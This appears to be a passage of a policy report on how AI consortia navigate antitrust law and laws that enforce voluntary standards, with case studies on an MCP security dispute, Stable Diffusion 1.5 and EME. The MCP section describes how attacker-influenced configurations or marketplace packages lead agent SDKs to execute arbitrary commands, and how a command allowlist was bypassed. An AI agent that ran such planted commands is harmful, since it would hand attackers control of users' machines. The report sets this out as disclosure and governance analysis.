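Companies might keep their promises to pause if they all agreed to pause together, and a consortium would be a natural place to make that agreement. But many of its members are competitors, and competition law restricts what they may agree on, even for the sake of safety. Other laws can strengthen a consortium's rules by turning a voluntary standard into a duty that a regulator or a customer enforces.

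### Why safety is a weak defence

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement does more harm than good to competition. Anyone whose business or property suffers from an illegal agreement can sue for three times the loss. The EU's equivalent, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, covers both agreements between companies and decisions by their associations, so a consortium's rule can itself break the law.

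If competing developers agree to hold back a model, customers lose a product that one of them would otherwise have sold. The loss is the same whether the developers were worried about cyberattacks or about their profits. An agreement to exclude a firm can also deprive customers of its products. Companies that want to exclude a competitor can nearly always find something unsafe about it.

The US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price, and the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by assuming that "competition itself is unreasonable". The ruling makes a joint pause in AI development harder to defend in court, because a main argument for a pause is that competition makes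 developers careless.

A safety concern doesn't excuse packing a vote either. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential US electrical code. Scientists had some reason to worry that burning plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes. But the steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association behind the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to approve plastic lost 394 to 390. The Court refused to protect this as political lobbying, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law. MCP's usual rule that newcomers need sponsors from two organisations would make a working group harder to pack.

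A consortium can also be liable for what its volunteers do. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers. Hydrolevel, which sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, had begun to take business from an older company. An executive of that company helped run the ASME committee that oversaw this part of the code. He and the committee's chairman arranged for ASME to send a letter implying that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and the older company's sales staff used the letter to discourage customers from buying them. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable, although it was a non-profit and had gained nothing. The Linux Foundation could face the same liability if an MCP maintainer used an official ruling to disparage an employer's competitor. MCP's practice of giving disputes to a core maintainer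 with a different employer therefore also helps protect the foundation legally.

Expelling a member is less legally risky than it sounds. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops, had not automatically broken the law by expelling a shop without a hearing. The shop had not shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete. A company expelled from the AAIF could still use MCP under its open licence. Losing a certificate that every large customer demands would be much more serious, and a court would examine it more closely.

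In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. The carmakers had reached the agreement in regular technical meetings. The Commission did not object to their other joint work, such as standardising the opening through which drivers add the cleaning fluid. An AI consortium should therefore write its safety rules as minimums and leave every member free to exceed them.

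### What protects standard-setting

The US Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust suits by requiring courts to judge their standard-setting under the rule of reason. It also limits a successful plaintiff to its actual loss if the body notifies the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting work on a standard. For example, if a body wrongly shut out a vendor, which lost $2 million in profits, the usual judgment would be triple that, or $6 million. A body that had given notice would owe $2 million, plus interest and legal costs.

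The Act protects only the body itself from triple damages, so the companies that take part can still owe them. It also doesn't cover agreements to fix prices or divide up markets. To qualify, the body must have procedures that are open, balanced between different interests and based on consensus, with due process and a way to appeal. The AI Alliance might not qualify, because its published rules contain no formal appeal. MCP has appeals, but they end with two lead maintainers from one company, who can veto anything.

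The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors describe when a standard will normally not restrict competition:

- participation in setting the standard is unrestricted
- the procedure for adopting it is transparent
- nobody has an obligation to comply with it
- access to it is available on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms

A standard that fails one of these conditions may still be legal, but the companies then have to consider its actual effect on the market.

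Most of the requirements described so far would satisfy the condition about compliance. For example, a developer may ignore a MUST in the MCP specification and still sell the product, as long as it doesn't claim to conform. A consortium would break the condition if it made members promise to sell only products that conform. It would take a bigger risk if it also put pressure on outsiders, as in the guidelines' example of a manufacturers' association that sets a standard and presses other companies not to market products that don't comply.

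Under the AI Alliance's notice for formal meetings, taking part "does not commit any participant to use any specific technology" or restrict its use or sale. This helps the alliance avoid an illegal agreement, but it also means that membership can't oblige a company to keep a dangerous model off the market.

The AI Alliance also bans confidential information from its projects, discussions and events, partly to help it comply with competition law. It would have to change this rule before it could run anything like SAFE, the proposed exchange for confidential incident reports. Sharing a description of an attack poses little risk to competition. Sharing release dates, prices or product plans poses more, so whoever runs such an exchange should remove them from reports before passing them on.

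### A refused certificate and a ban on releases

The hypothetical consortium allows a model to complete at most 20 per cent of the tasks in its cyberattack test. Suppose a member's new model completes 25 per cent.

The consortium could refuse the model a certificate. It has published the test and the limit, and it applies them to members and outsiders alike. The developer can still release the model without the certificate, and customers can decide how much the result matters. The certificate may improve competition, because customers now know more about what they are buying. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the consortium would have a good defence unless its members had picked the limit to keep out a competitor.

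Alternatively, the members could agree not to release any model that scores above 20 per cent. The number and the motive are the same, but no customer, not even a security company that wants to test its own defences, could get such a model from any member. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that coordinated limits on releases could resemble an agreement to restrict output, which may be illegal per se. It adds that public-safety justifications "do not fare well" even under the rule of reason.

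Refusing to host the model is legally closer to refusing the certificate, because the consortium decides only what appears on its own pages. A rule that expels any member for releasing such a model anywhere is closer to the ban, because the members have in effect promised each other not to release one. A board that is unsure about a rule can first ask what a developer who fails the test is still free to do.

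Members who want the ban can ask a legislature to impose it. US competition law generally protects companies that lobby for a law together, even one that would hurt their competitors. The same companies can't simply impose the ban themselves by contract.

### What competition authorities said in 2026

US authorities have offered developers little certainty. In late 2024 the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, which included "safety zones" for arrangements they would not normally challenge. They then opened an inquiry into a replacement, with comments due by 24 April 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026). Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the department's antitrust division, agreed that companies needed clear guidance and called collaborations that help competition "not only permissible but also encouraged" (Arnold & Porter, 2026).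 He was more guarded about AI, saying he wanted the country to be a giant in the field but also wanted to make sure that companies weren't "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

The uncertainty already affects what companies discuss. By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, were exchanging information about "adversarial distillation", which means training a new model on an existing model's answers without permission. The companies weren't sure what they could lawfully tell each other, according to a Bloomberg report that the International Center for Law & Economics cites. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, later testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it, according to Just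 Security.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading developers to slow down together and for the government to let them discuss doing so. Three days later the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, stressed that he was giving a personal opinion but argued that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson thinks such regulations would protect established companies from newcomers.

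Officials elsewhere were no more encouraging. The EU's competition chief argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). A senior US official wanted to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them. By October, the Trump administration was calling the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

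Private plaintiffs acted before the authorities did. On 18 September four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and so made the subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

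*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs could easily lose, because several executives praising the same idea on the same day may not amount to an agreement. A consortium should still take the suit seriously because its minutes, votes and signed policies would be much better evidence of an agreement than a few essays and posts.

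### A possible exemption

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced a bill that would protect some cooperation on AI security. According to Just Security, it covers six categories of risk, including help with biological weapons, threats to critical infrastructure, and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or switch off AI. Companies could share information about these risks and coordinate delays in developing or releasing models. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce one of those risks. They would have to notify the Department of Justice before any coordinated delay, and the department could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to make the risks worse.

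The article was written by people who helped develop the proposal, so it is not neutral, but it makes a good case that official guidance would not be enough. FTC guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, such as the four chatbot subscribers. Congress addressed a similar worry in 2015 by passing a law that let companies share information about cyberattacks, even though the authorities had issued reassuring guidance a year earlier.

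For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of competition lawyers about agreements to slow the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the *Professional Engineers* decision and doubted that authorities should trade competition against safety at all. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Some senators have nevertheless tried to attach one to a defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

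The Schiff and Banks bill would probably help a closed group of US developers more than an open consortium. One of the bill's categories is the theft or weaponisation of AI by China and three other countries. The AAIF would be poorly suited to discussing that because its members include Huawei and Alibaba.

### Laws that give voluntary rules force

Some laws can make a company answer for breaking a rule that it adopted voluntarily. They vary in how they use a consortium's text.

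| Law | Whom it binds | Where voluntary rules come in | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | Most companies doing business in the US | A company falsely claims to follow them | Usually none for a first offence |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | A developer writes them into its safety framework | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Developers that offer such models in the EU | A developer uses a code or standard to show that it complies | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
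| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices, and some foundations | A maker follows a recognised standard, or a foundation adopts a security policy | 2.5% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; none for foundations acting as stewards |

### False claims of compliance

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. A company doesn't have to follow a consortium's standard, but if it advertises that it follows it, the claim has to be true.

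In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC allegations that it had made two false claims. It had told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them for advertising by default, and it had said that it followed the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, a trade group. The FTC could seek a fine because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case. For a first deceptive claim, the FTC usually gets an order forbidding the conduct, and large fines follow only if the company breaks that order.

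The FTC has applied the same law to exaggerated claims about AI, such as DoNotPay's advertising of a "robot lawyer". BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) cites the case as evidence that regulators don't need an AI law to act. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes for industry, so it has an interest in arguing that they matter. But it plausibly adds that voluntary standards often help courts and regulators decide what counts as reasonable conduct. If a developer ignored a widely accepted guideline, a plaintiff could cite it in a negligence case, even if the consortium had set no penalty.

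A consortium can deceive customers too. TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites, promised to recheck each site every year. The FTC found that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks, and in 2014 the company agreed to pay $200,000. A consortium that lets vendors assess themselves, as CNCF did at first with its certificate for AI platforms, should make that clear to anyone who sees the label.

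The White House accord of 29 September 2026 could produce more claims of this kind. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and give the results to a committee of each company's board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It isn't legally enforceable, though it leaves open the possibility of later laws (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*). But a company that told customers an auditor had approved its controls when no auditor had assessed them would risk an FTC case. The day after the accord, news came that the FTC would investigate AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over possible harm to consumers (Ruberry, 2026,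 *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

Section 5 works best with precise standards. "Our SDK passes every required MCP test" is either true or false on a given date, whereas it would be hard to prove that a company had lied about being responsible. Section 5 also gives cautious companies a reason to make no claims, so customers have to ask for them.

### California's SB 53

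SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If the developer of such a model and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million, the developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, protects its unreleased weights and uses outside evaluators.

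The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name any standards or require a developer to adopt a particular one. But if a large developer commits in its framework to having every model tested under a consortium's published method before release, and then skips the test, it has broken its own framework and California's attorney general can seek a fine. The sanction s for that violation rises from zero to as much as $1 million without a consortium vote.

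A developer can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. This rule would not have stopped the companies that weakened their promises to pause, but it makes such changes harder to hide.

The thresholds exclude most open projects. A university that fine-tunes someone else's model, or a start-up with $20 million in revenue, doesn't need a framework. But the law has no general exemption for open weights, so a company as large as Meta can't avoid it by releasing a frontier model's weights.

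### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts duties on anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model and offers it in the EU, whether or not they charge for it. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Every such developer must document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets people use, change and share the model freely and they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They must still have the copyright policy and publish the data summary. A model under Apache 2.0, the AI Alliance's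 default, could qualify for the exemption, but a licence that forbids commercial use would rule it out.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which independent experts drafted with contributions from companies, researchers and civil society. Companies that sign the code can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show in some other way that they meet the same legal duties. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and calls for risk assessments before release and, in most cases, outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic,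 Google, IBM and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Signing is therefore voluntary in a narrow sense, since a company that doesn't sign still has the duties and may have to answer more questions. This makes the code much stronger than a consortium's guideline, even where both include the same tests.

A harmonised standard is stronger still. The Commission asks the official European standards bodies to write one. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. A consortium's own document can't get this status directly. Its members would have to bring the text to one of the official bodies and persuade the other participants, who might change the wording, to adopt it.

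The AI Alliance could have duties under the Act. If it publishes a Tapestry base model in the EU, it will probably count as the model's provider, even though it is a non-profit. A participant that trains the model further could also become a provider. The Commission's guidance suggests a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. If training the base model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, a participant that used more than 3 × 10²⁴ to train its own version would normally have to meet the Act's requirements for its changes, whatever the alliance's licence allowed.

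### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers, the companies that put products on the market. It sets lighter rules for an "open-source software steward", an organisation that isn't the manufacturer but gives sustained support to open software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. Foundations can qualify. A steward must be a legal entity, so MCP's steward would probably be the Linux Foundation or its company LF Projects rather than the AAIF, which is a fund within the foundation.

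A steward must have a documented security policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, and it must cooperate with the authorities. It must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it is involved in developing the software. It must also report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development, such as a break-in at a server where maintainers build the code.

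The reporting rules have applied to manufacturers since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer has to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and more detail within 72 hours. It is less clear when the rules start to apply to stewards. The article that extends the rules to them takes effect with most of the Act on 11 December 2027, so on a literal reading stewards have 15 months longer than manufacturers. It would still be sensible for a foundation to set up its reporting now, because manufacturers that use its code already need to know about exploited flaws quickly.

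Authorities can order a steward to correct a breach, but they can't fine the steward. The exemption makes sense because a large fine could close a foundation that thousands of companies rely on. Manufacturers will probably put more pressure on foundations than the authorities do. From December 2027, manufacturers must take due care when they build open-source components into their products, and they must report any vulnerability they find to the component's maintainers. A company that could be fined €15 million has good reason to ask for the foundation's security policy, and perhaps to help pay for carrying it out.

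The Act is about cybersecurity, so it would cover an MCP server that lets an attacker read private files. It would be less help to someone whose agent misunderstood an instruction and deleted the wrong folder.

### Contracts that cite a standard

A customer can make a standard binding without a new law by writing it into a contract. A hospital that buys an AI agent could require the supplier to follow MCP's rules on installing local servers, including the dialog that displays the full command. If the dialog is missing, the hospital can refuse delivery, withhold payment or sue. The hospital's staff can check for the dialog by installing a harmless server, even though MCP's own test suite isn't required to check for it.

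Governments buy enough software to influence whole markets. US policy directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards, where practical, instead of writing their own. Public buyers in the EU can also cite standards, but they generally have to accept equivalent solutions, so they can't reject a supplier merely for reaching the same level of safety by another method.

Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that lies about meeting a condition that matters to payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. A former employee had brought the case and received $2.61 million of the settlement. Such rewards make people more likely to report breaches, including those only insiders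 can see, such as a safety test that a developer skipped before release.

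## How disputes about safety have been settled

When people disagree about whether a safety rule should exist at all, the outcome depends much more on who has the power to decide than it does when a rule is already written down. A whistleblower can report a skipped test because a contract required it, but people arguing over whether to have a rule have no such document to cite. This was true of a 2026 dispute over how MCP starts programs and of two older disputes, one over an image generator and one over a web standard for copy-protected video.

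### MCP and local commands

An MCP client has to start a local server itself. The two then exchange messages through standard input and output, which is why MCP calls this method "stdio". The client usually reads the start command from a configuration file. Cantina's *how Anthropic's MCP stdio model turns configuration into code execution* explains that the official Python and TypeScript kits pass this command to the operating system, which runs it with the user's privileges.

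OX Security, which sells software-security tools, reported this behaviour to Anthropic in January 2026 and published its findings in April. It objected that the kits run whatever command they receive, whether or not the command starts an MCP server. This does no harm when the application's developer wrote the command, but some applications let other people influence it, for example through a web form or a configuration downloaded from a marketplace. A stranger may then be able to run programs on the machine. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* presents this as an architectural flaw because everyone who builds on the kits inherits it.

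OX estimates that the affected software has been downloaded more than 150 million times, and that there are over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations in total. These figures are a poor guide to how many people are in danger, because one machine can account for many downloads and an application is vulnerable only if an outsider can influence the command. Some press coverage also inflated the figures. In *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, bdtechtalks reported "more than 200,000 public servers", nearly thirty times the number OX counted as public.

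OX has firmer evidence that the problem is real. Its researchers ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers and made more than 30 reports to the developers of affected products.

OX wanted a change in the kits that would protect all of these products at once. The options included a list of permitted commands and "manifest-only" execution, in which an application can start only servers that its developer has defined beforehand. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that OX also proposed sandboxing commands, making marketplaces check what they list, and requiring developers to switch on a clearly named "dangerous mode" before running arbitrary commands.

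### The case for leaving the kits alone

Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour "expected". According to OX Security, Anthropic considered the existing design a secure default and thought developers should check any input they pass to it. Microsoft and LangChain, which makes a popular framework for building agents, gave similar answers, according to bdtechtalks.

The main argument for this position is that stdio exists to start local programs. A developer who uses a kit to run a command wants it to run, and the kit can't pick out the legitimate servers from thousands of possible programs. The maintainers also wanted MCP to suit many kinds of application, so they avoided limiting what developers could run.

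The project's security policy applies the same reasoning to bug reports. It lists intentional behaviours that don't count as vulnerabilities. Attacks between a client and a local server are among the most common, according to the Model Context Protocol summary of the policy. A malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", so the kit has no security boundary left to protect. The summary also notes that stdio "is not a sandbox", so anyone who wants to run a local server with fewer privileges has to enforce the separation themselves.

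Filtering commands might not work either. In the comments under Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, a reader who develops agent software argued that altering a command could break it or make it do something else. If the kits accepted only a few commands, an attacker who also supplied the server could put the malicious code there instead. The reader does not speak for Anthropic, but one of OX's findings supports the argument. Upsonic, a framework for building agents, already had a list of permitted commands, and OX bypassed it by passing options to permitted tools that install and run packages.

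Many of the vulnerable applications also had flaws of their own. LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, let people configure MCP without logging in, and OX's researchers found more than 915 copies on the public internet. A stranger should not have been able to change those settings, however strict the kits were.

These arguments are strong against filters but much weaker against a "dangerous mode". Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told bdtechtalks that the kits could block arbitrary commands by default and let developers enable them with a flag whose name warns them not to expose the function to users' input. Once a developer had set the flag, all commands would still work. React, a widely used library for building web pages, has a similar feature called "dangerouslySetInnerHTML".

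The flag would have limits too. A kit receives the same text whether the developer or a stranger wrote it, so every application that uses local servers might need the flag. Developers could then start adding it without thinking, much as users click through consent dialogs. But an auditor could search a company's code for the flag and check each use, which seems a worthwhile gain for little work.

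### Who decided, and what changed

The maintainers had the authority to decide on changes to both a kit's defaults and the specification. OX took its complaint to Anthropic, which had given MCP to the Linux Foundation a month earlier but still employed MCP's lead maintainer. Tom's Hardware describes Anthropic as still responsible for the official kits.

Under its policy, the project asks people to report vulnerabilities privately through GitHub. The maintainers of the affected kit assess the report, contact the maintainers of other kits that may share the problem, and consult the specification's maintainers if the fault lies there. This is a good way to coordinate a repair, but the reporter gets no independent hearing if the maintainers decide nothing needs repairing.

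OX asked Anthropic several times to change the design, then said it planned to publish. Anthropic did not object. In public notes from a meeting on 31 March, which Cantina quotes, the maintainers wrote, "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." So they agreed with OX, at least in outline, about what stdio does about two weeks before the public argument began.

According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic's only apparent response before publication was to quietly update its security guidance, advising developers to use stdio with caution. MCP already required clients to show users an installation command and ask for approval (SEP-1024). That rule helps someone installing a server on a laptop, but not when a web application takes a command from a stranger and runs it on the company's machine, because nobody there sees a dialog.

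In June the project adopted a charter for its Security Interest Group. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter* covers the isolation of local servers, ways for clients to verify the programs they start, and help for people whose vulnerability reports haven't reached the right maintainer. Anyone can join the group, and the listed participants work for GitHub, Nordstrom, Saxo Bank and Broadcom. Both facilitators, Den Delimarsky and Paul Carleton, work for Anthropic. The group can turn a problem into a formal proposal but can't approve one. The charter's agenda lists work on how the kits disclose vulnerabilities as in progress. It also lists a discussion of whether the protocol, the registry or a separate standard should protect the supply of server software, but nobody had volunteered to lead it.

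The July 2026 specification did not adopt OX's proposal. Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client still launches the server as a program on the same machine, and the stdio rules do not limit the command it uses. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026), who builds agent systems for companies, argues that the July version as a whole moved enforcement away from the protocol and towards the companies and developers who use it. Kale was writing about the wider redesign rather than OX's complaint, but OX had wanted the protocol to take more responsibility.

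The next version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is due on 30 March 2027, according to its roadmap. The core maintainers will stop reviewing proposals for that version in mid-January, so a new rule about commands would have to reach them by then. The maintainers of a software development kit could add a flag sooner, because it would change how programmers call the kit but not what MCP programs send each other.

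### Did the AAIF take part?

There is no public sign that the Agentic AI Foundation's governing board or technical committee took part in the dispute. As of October 2026, no title or summary in the foundation's index of posts and press releases mentions OX's complaint, though the board may have discussed it privately. The technical committee's absence is unsurprising because redesigning existing projects is not its job.

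The foundation's security and privacy working group could have written a proposal. According to Nalley, it had started work in February, after OX made its first report but before OX published. Instead, most of the foundation's public work on MCP security has been aimed at developers. It has published guides to protecting servers and introduced an exam, the MCPA, on MCP's design and security. Both fit the maintainers' view that developers should do the checking.

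A panel less dominated by Anthropic might well have reached the same decision. At a public discussion in New York on 2 and 3 April, maintainers from AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic described MCP as one layer of protection among several, alongside gateways, registries and identity controls. Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft said that "no one protocol is going to solve all security challenges", according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Microsoft had also told OX that the behaviour was by design. Letting MCP core maintainers from other companies review a lead's veto would remove one conflict of interest, but those companies also sell products built on the kits and would have to adapt those products.

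### What OX could still do

OX Security had lost the argument over the kits, so it went to the makers of individual products. Of the ten affected products in OX's table, three had been patched, six had only been reported as vulnerable, and one carried a warning. SecurityWeek gives a higher count, with more than ten serious vulnerabilities patched. Cantina describes how Cursor, an AI code editor, fixed a related problem by stopping its agent from changing sensitive MCP settings without approval.

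Marketplaces were another place to apply pressure. OX submitted a harmless test package to eleven of them, and nine published it. GitHub rejected it, so screening is possible.

OX could also write a SEP, with a working prototype of the flag, and look for a sponsor. But when asked how the project's leaders handle disagreements, Soria Parra said that "we disagree as a group together against the people who bring the proposal", according to WorkOS. That may help the maintainers work together, but it is discouraging for an outsider whose proposal they have already turned down. OX could also fork a kit and give it safer defaults, but most developers would probably keep using the official one.

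Publicity was the easiest option, and it also suited OX's business. The company now sells checks that flag risky uses of stdio in customers' code. In September it published a larger study of more than 15,000 MCP servers. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the study found further security shortcomings. OX has an interest in making MCP look dangerous, and Anthropic has one in avoiding an expensive redesign.

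### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion, an image generator, came out of research by computer scientists at LMU Munich and Runway, a company that makes AI tools for video. Stability AI, a London start-up, supplied the computing power for training and promoted the result. Version 1.4 became public in August 2022, and the partners then disagreed about when to release version 1.5.

In 2022, Stability AI was holding back Stable Diffusion 1.5. Daniel Jeffries, its chief information officer, wrote in a blog post that regulators and the public had asked the company to do more to stop people from using the model for illegal or harmful purposes. In September, US Representative Anna Eshoo had urged White House officials to deal with the release of a model she considered unsafe. Runway published the weights of 1.5 on Hugging Face anyway on 20 October.

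It was unclear who had the authority to decide whether to release the model. Runway had helped create it and had a copy of the weights, while Stability had paid for the training. If they had a written agreement about releases, neither company published it.

Stability asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face marked the page as disputed and waited for a formal legal request, noting that it did not know what agreements, if any, the companies had. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability for donating the computing power. Stability withdrew its request within about a day.

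Stability said publicly that it was waiting to release Stable Diffusion 1.5 for safety reasons, but its request to Hugging Face was about ownership. Hugging Face therefore had no reason to ask whether 1.5 was more dangerous than 1.4, which anyone could already download. That was probably the most useful question about the release, and an outside tester could have studied it by giving both versions the same harmful prompts.

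After withdrawing its request, Stability could still have sued, but it was unclear whether copyright covered model weights, and a court could not have recalled the copies. Stability had more control over its next model, Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it published itself that November after filtering much of the sexual material out of the training data. Many users disliked the results and stayed with 1.5.

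When several partners hold the same weights and have no agreement, the partner keenest to publish decides for everyone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If n partners each have an independent probability p of deciding that a release is safe, and any one of them can publish, the probability of a release is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

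If five partners decide independently, each with a 20 per cent chance of choosing to publish, and any one of them can publish alone, the probability of publication is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If publication needed three votes out of five, the probability would fall to about 6 per cent. Real partners influence each other, so these numbers are only illustrative, but requiring more votes does make publication less likely. It also makes the partners more likely to block a release that would have been safe.

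Project Tapestry could face this problem if the AI Alliance sends full weights to every participant. Before training starts, the participants could agree on how many of them must approve a release, which test results they need to see first, and what happens if they are still divided on the planned date. The last point is easy to forget, but if the default is to publish, anyone who wants to publish can refuse to compromise until that date.

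### Encrypted Media Extensions

Film companies protect online video with digital rights management (DRM). They encrypt the video and rely on a secret component in the viewer's browser to decrypt it. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) is a web standard that lets a page communicate with this component. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids bypassing such protections, so a researcher looking for security flaws in the component could be sued even without copying any films.

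The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, belonged to the W3C and had long opposed EME. As a compromise, it proposed that the W3C could publish the standard if members promised not to use section 1201 against people doing legitimate work such as security research. The W3C already required members to license royalty-free any patents that a standard needed, so a promise not to sue had some precedent.

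In July 2017 Tim Berners-Lee, then the W3C's director, overruled the objections and approved EME. He argued that companies would use DRM with or without a standard, and that DRM was safer for users inside a browser than in separate programs. Members had failed to agree on the promise not to sue, and the W3C would not require it.

The EFF appealed, and enough other members supported the appeal to force a membership vote. In September, 108 members voted to uphold the decision, 57 voted against and 20 abstained. Fewer than half of the W3C's members took part. The W3C published EME as an official recommendation on 18 September, and the EFF resigned the same day.

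The EFF had wanted binding protection for researchers, which this report would call a requirement. The W3C instead gave companies a guideline that encouraged them to adopt voluntary good practices for handling security reports.

The EFF could leave, but it could not stop EME, because the major browsers had supported it before the vote. By resigning, the EFF gave up its place in later discussions. It could still press for changes to the law. In 2018 US authorities broadened a temporary exemption from section 1201 for good-faith security research, which gave researchers some of the protection that the W3C had not. Unlike a W3C promise, which would have bound only members, an exemption applies to every company.

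### Facts, acceptable risk and cost

The parties in these disputes agreed on more of the facts than their public statements suggest.

| | MCP commands | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | EME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts they broadly accepted | The kits run the command they receive | People could misuse the model | Researchers could face legal claims |
| Main disagreement | Whether kits or applications should provide protection | Whether to publish before doing more safety work | Whether companies should give up a right to sue |
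| What ended the formal dispute | The maintainers refused a change | Stability withdrew its request | Members voted |
| Who was left with the cost | Developers, marketplaces and users | People harmed by misuse | Researchers and the public |

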